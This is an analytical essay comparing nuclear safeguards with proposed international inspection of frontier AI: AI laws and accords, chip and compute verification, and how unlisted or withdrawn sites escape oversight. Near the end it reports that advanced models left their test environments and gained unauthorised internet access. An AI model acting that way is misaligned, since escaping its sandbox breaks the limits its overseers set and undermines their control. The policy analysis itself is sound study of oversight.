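The public learns much less. Article 5 of the American agreement, which the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation reprints, restricts what the IAEA may publish, just as the French agreement does. Even if inspectors found a plant's accounts in perfect order, the IAEA could not publish the details to reassure critics.

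### The charge of discrimination

The strongest complaints now come from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries outside the great powers' alliances. In a working paper for an NPT meeting in 2025, it called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace. The NPT lets five members keep nuclear weapons and also exempts them from the inspections that every other member must accept.

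States outside the non-aligned group have made the same complaint. In 2013 a group of states that included Japan and Germany asked the nuclear-weapon states to open more of their plants to make the system less discriminatory. The 1967 offers were meant to satisfy these two countries, and evidently had not fully done so.

Unequal treatment also gives other countries an argument for refusing stronger inspections. The working paper states that voluntary measures "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations", which in effect means that no state should have to accept an Additional Protocol. Brazil and Iran made similar arguments at the 2025 meeting. In June 2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

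Few of the 47 would probably change their minds if the IAEA inspected more plants in America or China. Some have hardly any nuclear material and see little point in the paperwork, and Iran has its own reasons to avoid closer inspection. Indonesia's objection is harder to dismiss, because the country has accepted a protocol and received the IAEA's best conclusion. It told the same meeting that exempting any material or facilities was fundamentally incompatible with the protocol. It did not say whose exemptions it meant, and may have been thinking mainly of submarines.

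The complaint is harder to apply to submarines, because states without nuclear weapons can use a military exemption for them too. The United States plans to deliver three nuclear-powered submarines to Australia in the early 2030s, and Australia is still negotiating with the IAEA over how safeguards will work. China calls the plan a serious threat to the non-proliferation system. Australia says the IAEA will be able to meet its technical objectives throughout the submarines' lives. If Australia is right, a state could keep naval fuel secret and still show inspectors that none of it had gone into a bomb. That would be more than the voluntary offers achieve for civilian material.

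The opening debate at the NPT Review Conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was largely about weapons and wars. *NPT News in Review* (2026), published by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, reports that Costa Rica said the non-proliferation system could last only with progress on disarmament. Kenya complained that powerful countries were casting aside the law that protects weaker ones. France said it was meeting its disarmament obligations, and in the same statement mentioned an "upward adjustment" to its arsenal.

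The group's editorial on that week mentions the IAEA only in connection with Iran. The other delegations may not have dropped their complaint about unequal inspections, since the committee that deals with safeguards had not yet started work. The quarrel about arsenals affects that complaint because the exemption looks permanent if the arsenals are growing. Countries without nuclear weapons could tolerate it more easily in 1968, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had just signed a treaty that committed them to negotiate towards disarmament.

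### How good the replies are

One reply is that more inspections would cost too much. Inspecting every civilian plant in the five states would probably more than double the cost of safeguards, and the IAEA is already stretched. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also designed its new planning method to work within existing resources.

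This is a good argument against inspecting everything, but it does not show that ten facilities is the right number. If the IAEA added ten more plants and spent 100 inspector-days a year on each, the extra 1,000 days would be about an eighth of the 8,200 it needed for all its inspections in 1996. The five could afford that. To keep any of them from paying only for inspections it liked, they could pay into the general safeguards budget and let the IAEA choose the plants.

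The other reply is that the money is better spent in countries where a diversion would break the treaty. The five nuclear-weapon states never promised to do without nuclear weapons, so a diversion in France would not in itself breach the NPT as it would in Germany.

That argument holds for diversion, but it does not address the old commercial complaint. It also leaves out the narrower promises that the nuclear-weapon states have made. China has promised to use nuclear imports only for peaceful purposes, and Britain promised in 1998 to stop taking fissile material out of safeguards for weapons. Inspectors could help check both promises. India shows that this can work, because the IAEA inspects its designated civilian plants even though the NPT does not forbid India to have weapons.

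The non-aligned demand also has a weakness. A comprehensive agreement entitles the IAEA to look for undeclared nuclear material anywhere in a country, and in a nuclear-weapon state that search would soon lead to the weapons programme. The five could not fully accept such an agreement without opening the programme to inspectors or giving it up. NPT members recognised the problem in 2010, when they agreed that comprehensive safeguards should apply everywhere once all nuclear weapons had been eliminated. Brazil quoted this position at the 2025 meeting.

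Before then, the five nuclear-weapon states could list all their civilian material and give up the right to move it into weapons. Britain has come closest, but it gave up that right in a 1998 promise, not in its agreement with the IAEA.

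## Where AI laws, accords and proposals place military systems

Governments have started exempting military AI from oversight before any international AI inspectorate exists. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both leave out defence, though in different words. The American commitments of 2026 are voluntary, and their reported terms do not mention classified work. Researchers and campaigners have also drafted international schemes, including one that would cover only civilian AI and another that would restrict armies as tightly as companies.

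### The EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. European lawmakers wrote this exclusion into the Act, whereas the Court of Justice had to infer a similar one for nuclear energy in the Jason case.

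The article names defence and national security together, but recital 24 of the Act justifies their exemptions separately. For defence, it treats public international law as the better framework, particularly where AI is involved in lethal force. For national security, it relies on the EU's founding treaty, which makes this the "sole responsibility" of each member state.

National security is harder to define. It covers the work of intelligence services, for instance, but not ordinary policing, which the Act still regulates. The Act therefore exempts a face-recognition system that an intelligence service uses only to find spies, but regulates the same system if the police use it to find a burglar. The government decides, at least initially, whether a use counts as national security.

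In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied to telecoms companies even when a state had ordered them to keep customers' data for national security. The AI Act's wording on the type of entity looks like an attempt to prevent a similar ruling on AI.

Other countries have similar exclusions, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Governments often regulate military AI through unpublished rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether a government has secret rules or none.

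Many AI products have both civilian and military customers, which makes "exclusively" the most important word in the article. Recital 24 explains how the Act treats mixed cases:

| Case | What the Act covers |
|---|---|
| A company sells one system to hospitals and to an army | The company's duties, but not the army's military use |
| A company builds a system only for a defence ministry | Nothing |
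| An army adopts a product designed for civilians | The civilian product, but not the army's military use |
| A police force borrows a military system | The police's use, and the police must make the system comply |

The Act's military exclusion may not cover frontier AI models, because Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems" and the Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. A court would probably extend the exclusion to a model that a company supplied only to an army. A model that a defence ministry trained for itself would fall outside the chapter anyway, since the chapter applies to models put on the market.

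The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model itself or through outside experts, and fine the developer. No government draws up a list of eligible models, so on paper the Commission has more freedom to choose what it inspects than the IAEA has in any nuclear-weapon state.

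Suppose a developer sells a model to banks and to a defence ministry, then retrains a copy on classified data for the ministry alone. The Commission can examine the original, and the ministry benefits from any faults the Commission finds, but the Act's exclusion probably covers the copy. Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty draws its line at roughly the same point, where special processing for defence begins. If the developer also removed the copy's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, the version outside the Act would be the more dangerous one.

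### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, but the convention binds only those that ratify it.

Article 3 of the convention treats national defence separately from national security, whereas the AI Act exempts them together. Its fourth paragraph places "matters relating to national defence" outside the convention altogether. The drafters had little choice, because the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from the organisation's remit.

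Under the second paragraph, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. The exemption assumes that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions.

So a government that lets its intelligence service search phone records with AI can leave the search outside the convention, but in using that exemption it accepts that the search must respect human rights. The defence paragraph has no such condition, though this matters less because other treaties, including the laws of war, still bind the armed forces.

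The convention handles mixed use differently from the Act because it covers "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, not products. If a company offers a model to the public and to an army, the convention covers its civilian business but not the army's use. Training a model under a defence contract would probably fall outside the convention, although it does not define national defence. The convention also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would often not cover a frontier model in training, even a civilian one.

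No outside inspector checks any of this. Each state reports on its own measures to a conference of the parties and must provide its own oversight bodies. The convention therefore has no equivalent of selecting sites for inspection, so a dishonest state would have no inspected site to withdraw.

### The White House accord and the evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and with co-founder Greg Brockman for OpenAI. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

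Each company promised four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from breaking into computer systems.

- An internal team will check that these controls work.

- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same thing.

- A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

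The accord is voluntary for now, and the companies will meet to agree on standards. It allows that these steps might later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single way of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

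The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. The quoted passages do not mention government customers or classified work. They refer to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". Read literally, that includes a model the company has adapted for the Pentagon, because it is still one of the company's models. But all the duties fall on companies, so the accord would not cover a model the government trained itself, even though the president signed it.

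The omission matters because the AI industry already does classified work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The following month Trump issued a separate directive on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

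According to an analysis by Fudan University in Shanghai, this memorandum places responsibility for AI within the military and intelligence chains of command. The memorandum also restricts companies from changing the service they provide for national security missions without the government's knowledge and approval. The analysis cites the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which suggested that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic prompted this restriction.

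The memorandum and the accord could place conflicting demands on a company. If its internal team found that a model on a classified network was behaving dangerously, the accord would commit the company to fixing the problem, but the memorandum could require it to get government approval first. The government would probably approve an urgent fix, but it might be less willing if the fix made the model refuse tasks that the Pentagon wanted done.

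Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised closer outside scrutiny. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and committed the company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. An evaluator working inside a company could in principle watch a model being trained, while an ordinary auditor might see only the finished model or a report about it.

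It is unclear whether either promise extends to classified work. Even if it does, an evaluator would need a security clearance from the government to see that work, so the government could keep evaluators away from a military project without asking the company to break its promise. On the civilian side, the company would hold the power over selection that the IAEA has, unless it agreed to give that power up.

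### What the United States and China have agreed

Washington and Beijing announced an AI dialogue in late September 2026, after Trump received Xi Jinping in the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, to meet again in or by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

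Neither quoted statement distinguishes civilian from military AI. Neither provides for inspections, so there were none from which to exempt the armed forces. The statements also do not define an incident, so it is unclear whether a government would have to report one caused by its own military.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts discussed how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks with AI. She thought both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting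 nuclear command systems. A channel used that way would cover military systems, but only after an incident had occurred.

In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the dialogue was under way and the two countries were still establishing the channel. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges would help each country run its own tests but would not let it check the other's.

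Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Bessent then told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

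If Bessent's account is right, the leaders' most specific commitment on AI concerns military systems, which the European texts leave out. It is also broader than the commitment Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the White House included the Biden commitment in its written account of the meeting, while the only source for the newer one is a television interview. The newer commitment would also be very hard to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a commander weighs a machine's recommendations or approves them all.

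Trump showed no interest in international inspection that month. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### Certifying countries for civilian AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's regulators enforced agreed minimum standards on civilian AI. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

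The model is civil aviation, where a United Nations agency audits each country's system for overseeing airlines and publishes the results. If the American aviation authority finds that a country falls short, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Few governments want to lose access to such a large market, so they have a reason to keep up their standards.

Because countries might be reluctant to punish a big trading partner, the proposal would make enforcement a condition of certification after some lead time. A country that kept importing from an uncertified partner would risk losing its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the rules only if they acted together.

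The plan leaves military AI for later, for three reasons. Most leading AI models came from private companies. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, and the federal government about $3 billion. Regulating civilian AI also looked feasible, because governments were already discussing domestic laws. And arms control tends to be slow and often fails, so Trager and colleagues did not want civilian rules to wait for it. They thought military AI might be even more dangerous, since armies compete harder than companies and may take greater risks. They wanted governments to work on it in parallel.

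They also expected civilian rules to influence armies indirectly, because military technology often depends on civilian products and inspectors could test their methods on companies before anyone tried them on armies. Such influence is plausible for a model that an army buys ready-made, but less so for one that a company builds or retrains for the army.

The proposal's main penalty, a trade ban, would hardly work on armies, though the proposal does not give this as a reason for exempting military AI. A trade ban hurts a company that wants to export, but a defence ministry that builds AI for its own use has no foreign customers to lose.

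The proposal is inconsistent about what counts as civilian AI. It defines all AI as civilian unless a government directly controls its development for sensitive work such as defence or spying, but elsewhere it bases the distinction on how people use the technology. A commercial model on a classified Pentagon network is civilian under the definition, because a private company built it, but military by its use. The definition would also let a government take a project out of the scheme by bringing it under its own authority, much as France can assign nuclear material to defence.

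The proposal's main nuclear comparison is with the IAEA, which sends its own inspectors. Under the proposed scheme, national regulators would deal with companies instead, so countries with leading laboratories would have less reason to fear that foreigners might learn how to copy their models. West Germany and Japan had a similar worry about trade secrets in 1967. A country that lacked the staff could still ask the new organisation to monitor its companies directly.

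Trager and colleagues describe an "IAEA for AI" as a body that would cover both civilian and military uses. That would go well beyond the IAEA's role in the nuclear-weapon states.

### A treaty that binds the state

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft would ban artificial superintelligence, with no military exemption. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Each state would promise not to develop it and to stop anyone else in its territory from doing so.

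The reason is the danger described in the preamble, which warns that superintelligence would lead to the death of everyone. An annotation compares a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, it makes no difference whether a company or an army builds it. A reader who thinks the danger is smaller, or that a government could control such a system, has much less reason to accept the same rule for both.

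The treaty would set its limits by the amount of computing used in training:

| Calculations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The state reports the run in advance, and a new agency may monitor, pause or refuse it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³. The general ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold, which only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The proposal describes its numbers as guesses.

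The agency would also monitor chips. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, into declared facilities. This limit would make secret training slow. Even at its theoretical maximum of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. But it could reach 10²² in about a week, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could still carry out a run that the state should have reported.

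The draft would require an army's data centre to be registered like any other. It protects military secrets by adjusting how inspectors work, without restricting what they may inspect. The agency would adapt its methods to a cluster's "sensitivity as relevant to national security", and an annotation calls for inspectors to learn only what they need.

The two proposals give very different answers to the questions that separate the nuclear agreements:

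| | Trager and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is open | Each state, by choosing which projects to run itself for sensitive purposes | The treaty, which covers all large clusters |
| Who selects what to check | The organisation audits countries, and national regulators check companies | The agency monitors all declared clusters and can inspect suspected sites |
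| What a state may take out | Projects it brings under its own authority | Nothing on its own decision, short of leaving the treaty |
| What inspectors verify | That national oversight meets minimum standards | That nobody uses the chips for banned work |

The agency's council could grant exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars, if two-thirds of its 15 members approved. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have seats on the agency's council but no veto. A simple majority could order an inspection of a suspected site, including a military one, and the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the state would have to approve the members of the inspection team, which could let it delay the inspection.

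The nuclear precedents in the annotations include the NPT, the IAEA and treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own weapons. SALT I froze the number of their strategic missile launchers, and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned an entire class of missiles. These treaties fit the proposal better than the voluntary offers do, because in them nuclear powers accepted limits on their armed forces. But the two governments checked each other's compliance themselves, whereas the proposed treaty would give an international agency a permanent place inside military AI programmes.

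The annotations also cite the United States' withdrawal from the intermediate-range treaty in 2019. The draft would make leaving much harder. A state would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters during that year. If it then developed superintelligence anyway, other states could respond with sabotage or military strikes.

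## Applying the nuclear arrangements to frontier AI

If a great power made a voluntary offer for AI, it would list some of its data centres, and an international agency would choose which of them to inspect. The agency might learn a good deal about those sites, but it could not tell other governments whether the country was respecting a limit on AI development, because the country could do the forbidden work at an unlisted site. How much this matters depends on what the inspections are for, and on whether inspectors can track chips and models as nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium.

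### What inspectors could count

Nuclear inspectors track a material they can weigh, while AI inspectors could try to count chips, training calculations, or a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

Chips are the easiest part of frontier AI to count, because few companies can make them. Belfield (2024) argues for an AI version of the IAEA partly for this reason, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each item that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. An agency that could read those companies' sales records would know roughly how many chips each country had bought.

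Finding the chips afterwards is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts by the research group Epoch AI that put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owner, but could link only about 15% of the total to specific buildings. It looked for large sites and relied on public sources, so inspectors with legal powers would do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

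Small sites are much harder to find than large ones. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building that size. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and uses the same air-conditioning units as an ordinary office. The table takes its estimates of detectability from Koopmanschap and Barten, but not its assumption that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum.

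| Chips at the site | Could outsiders find it? | Time to do 10²⁴ calculations | Time to do 5 × 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very probably, even if the owner hides it | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner hides it | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | With difficulty | 29 days | 40 years |
| 100 | Hardly ever from outside | 289 days | 400 years |

Small hidden sites therefore threaten a strict limit much more than a loose one, and researchers disagree widely about where the limit should be. Only four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set one, and the thresholds at which they would ban training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. AI has no agreed counterpart to the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium. Unlike the plutonium figure, any AI limit would also have to keep falling, because better algorithms let developers reach the same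 capability with less computing.

Inspectors could try to account for the calculations at a data centre as they account for plutonium at a reprocessing plant. At the rate assumed above, 400,000 chips could do about 5 × 10²⁷ calculations in a year, so a run of 5 × 10²⁶ would use a tenth of that capacity. If the operator's records put a tenth of the capacity down to repairs and idle time, that entry could hide the whole run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest checking the records against power meters and other sensors, but warn that the method has unsolved technical problems.

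Weights are the most important item to control and the hardest. Material accountancy, the basis of nuclear safeguards, can detect the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the vault then holds 8 kg less. It cannot detect the copying of a model, because the original stays where it was and the inventory still balances. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte portable drive, though guards might catch a person carrying it.

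Inspectors would also have to judge what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the IAEA is strong because it can make physical measurements, such as counting centrifuges, and that no equivalent measurement exists for AI capabilities. An inspector may have to be as capable as a model to test it.

### Borrowing the IAEA's methods

Some writers rejected the whole comparison early. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argued that the two technologies were too different. Researchers have since asked which methods might still be useful.

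Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools and discusses three in detail. She thinks a shared database of news reports, patents, shipping records and other public sources is highly feasible, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting as medium, because AI companies already publish documents on their models' capabilities and risks but could stop. She rates a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre as low, because it would need an international body with the power to demand it.

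Nuclear accountancy starts with that inventory, so the IAEA's most important tool is the least feasible of the three. Krawec does not draw this conclusion, and she leaves aside the differences between comprehensive and voluntary agreements, which matter most for the great powers. China set a poor precedent for her middle option when it stopped reporting its civilian plutonium just before the figures would have become significant.

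Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking what a state has declared and making sure that it has left nothing out. According to von Knebel's *Case Study*, an undated study of safeguards and their lessons for AI, the IAEA moved from the first ("correctness") to the second ("completeness") after failures in countries such as Iraq, which in theory had complied fully with the 1990 standards. The voluntary offers, which cover only selected plants, were never extended to check for completeness.

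For AI, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to do both jobs:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three need little new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The others need much more engineering research, and until that is done a state could probably get around them. The information barrier for warhead components had a similar weakness, since the IAEA never authenticated it.

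Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) says that more access can often make up for missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes this idea furthest, proposing that the United States and China put inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages, work logs and records of computer use. An inspector could then ask an engineer why a large job was running, which is simpler than designing a tamper-proof chip.

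That would probably work technically, but it would require far more access than the IAEA has ever had, and it would expose trade secrets. The article argues in response that states can easily steal AI companies' secrets anyway. But knowing that rivals spy on them has rarely persuaded governments to share their own secrets.

### Civilian and military work on the same machines

Military and civilian nuclear work overlap, but they usually differ physically, for example in how enriched the uranium is. A data centre could run a hospital's model in the morning and help an army choose targets in the afternoon, using the same chips and with no visible change.

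*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how to stop states using nominally civilian chips for military work that an agreement forbids. Devices attached to the chips might block training on dangerous biological data. More speculatively, they might detect that a chip was controlling a military drone and shut the chip down. The paper adds that states may not need such checks on civilian chips if their intelligence services can find the other side's military sites.

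An exemption for "defence" would also cover a great deal of ordinary work. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that armies will mostly use AI for things other than weapons, such as maintenance, logistics and helping people make decisions. Exempting everything an army does with AI would exempt the scheduling of lorry servicing as well as the nuclear command system.

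Separating the work by building would be easier. A government could do its classified work in its own data centres and leave the commercial ones open to inspectors, who would never need to sort classified jobs from civilian ones. But a model can be transferred between data centres in minutes, so the inspectors would know which chips were civilian without knowing where the models had gone.

Partial inspection suits AI better than nuclear energy in one respect. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian news report on an analysis in *Foreign Affairs*, notes that private companies lead AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. An inspector at a commercial AI laboratory might therefore see a model that the armed forces later adapt, while an inspector at an American power station learns almost nothing about warheads.

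### What the inspections would be for

The American and British nuclear offers were meant to reassure foreign competitors, and inspecting a few well-chosen plants was enough to do that. The same could be true in AI. If American companies had to wait a month for safety tests before releasing a model, they would complain that their Chinese rivals did not. Inspections at three or four leading Chinese laboratories could largely answer that complaint, even if the Chinese army stayed outside the scheme.

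Several recent proposals would be much harder to carry out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. This system would most need to restrain the countries running it. The voluntary offers were never meant to restrain the nuclear-weapon states, so any success they had is not evidence that similar inspections could enforce a limit on AI training.

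Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity big enough to break an agreement must be under control. A military exemption contradicts this unless the exempt sites are too small to break the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if nobody can find hidden data centres, inspectors will monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show". They are worried about cheating, but a voluntary offer would have the same result even if everyone obeyed the rules.

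A great power might also gain more by evading a limit on AI than by diverting civilian plutonium. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. That is a reason to doubt that AI needs an NPT, but it also suggests a worry about countries that already lead, which the article does not discuss. A country with thousands of warheads gains little from another 8 kg of plutonium, but a better model could give its army a capability it has never had.

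*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes that countries verify military AI itself, with several parties checking how much computing each programme uses. This would cover the right sites if the aim is restraint. The paper hypothesises that the risks of military AI rise more closely with computing than those of AI in general, and the proposal depends on this. A small model steering a swarm of drones might be a counterexample.

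### What Washington and Beijing would gain

President Johnson gave up very little in 1967 and removed an obstacle to a treaty that the United States wanted. Neither the United States nor China can give up so little in a bargain over AI if the inspections are meant to limit its AI development. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training methods. Limiting inspections to counting chips and checking companies' safety procedures might avoid part of the Chinese objection, but would reveal less.

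The best reason for either country to accept is that it would learn about the other. An AI system that escaped control in Shenzhen could do damage in California, and vice versa. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* therefore predicts that the United States and China will come under pressure to slow down at around the same time. This gives them a reason to inspect each other's companies, but each would probably still want to keep its military projects secret.

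Trade could provide another reason. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries because it cannot be sure how buyers will use them. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on use could let American companies sell more. Belfield would allow advanced chips only into countries whose AI regulation an international agency had certified. That would be a strong incentive for countries that import their chips but a weak one for the United States, and it would weaken for China as China's own chips improved.

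The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, expects a bad bargain because, it says, China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements and using its power to avoid enforcement. The nuclear offers neither confirm nor refute this. The IAEA has not reported that China broke its agreement, but the agreement is very easy to keep because it lets China choose the sites and withdraw the material.

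Chatham House thinks lasting AI governance may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is worse than cooperating. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as a shock that got rivals to cooperate quickly. But a shock may not be enough. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it too simple to say that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The NPT opened for signature 23 years after the bombings.

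### Two rules for two million accelerators

A hypothetical case with assumed figures shows how much inspectors would see under each nuclear rule. A country has 2 million accelerators, which are specialised AI chips. It lists data centres that hold 1.6 million of them and keeps the other 400,000 for defence. The agency selects listed sites that hold 400,000 accelerators, so it inspects 20% of the country's total. Each accelerator does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, and other governments are worried about a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

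Together, the unlisted accelerators do 1.6 × 10²⁰ calculations a second, so they could finish the run in about 36 days, and the agency would have no right to know about it.

The sites that the country lists but the agency does not select are an even bigger gap. They hold 1.2 million accelerators, which together could finish the same run in 12 days. The agency could select one of these sites during that time, but only if it had some reason to. If the country could withdraw the inspected sites on ten days' notice, it could finish the run there 46 days after giving notice, and the inspectors would correctly report that it had followed the rules.

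A longer list would help little unless it covered nearly all of the country's accelerators. If the country listed all but 100,000 and the agency inspected every site on the list, the run would still take only 145 days. It would take more than a year only if fewer than 40,000 accelerators, or 2% of the country's total, were kept out of inspection. The nuclear-weapon states have ten facilities under IAEA safeguards, which suggests that any great power is far from accepting inspection on that scale.

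Under a rule like Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty, inspectors could examine every accelerator until someone used it to adapt a model specially for defence. They could watch the training run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations from the first day, even on the defence ministry's own machines, as long as it was producing a general-purpose model. They would have to stop when the ministry began to retrain a copy on classified data. If the retraining took 1% as many calculations, 400,000 accelerators would finish it in less than nine hours.

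| What the country does | Voluntary offer | Euratom-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a general model at a selected site | Inspectors see it, unless the country withdraws the site | Inspectors see it |
| Trains it at a listed site that the agency has not selected | They miss it | They see it |
| Trains it at an unlisted defence site | They miss it | They see it |
| Retrains a copy for the armed forces at a defence site | They miss it | They know the original but miss the copy |
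| Uses the military copy | They miss it | They miss it |
| Declares the whole run military at the start | They miss it | They miss it, if the country's word is final |

The Euratom-style rule is much better at revealing large training runs, because military models often begin as general ones. But it works only if the country cannot decide when special adaptation starts. France can assign uranium to defence while it is still ore. Similarly, a defence ministry could add some classified data on the first day and call the entire run military. Inspectors would then miss the same 36 days as under the voluntary offer.

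It would also be expensive, because the agency would have to cover five times as many accelerators as in the voluntary case and visit sites where officials would want to hide most of their work.

### The case for partial oversight

The strongest reason to inspect only commercial AI is that commercial AI is dangerous enough by itself to justify inspection. Digi24 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that advanced models left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Inspectors could investigate such failures, and check that companies had fixed them, without visiting military sites. The nuclear offers lend this argument little support because they dealt with diversion and trade, not accidents.

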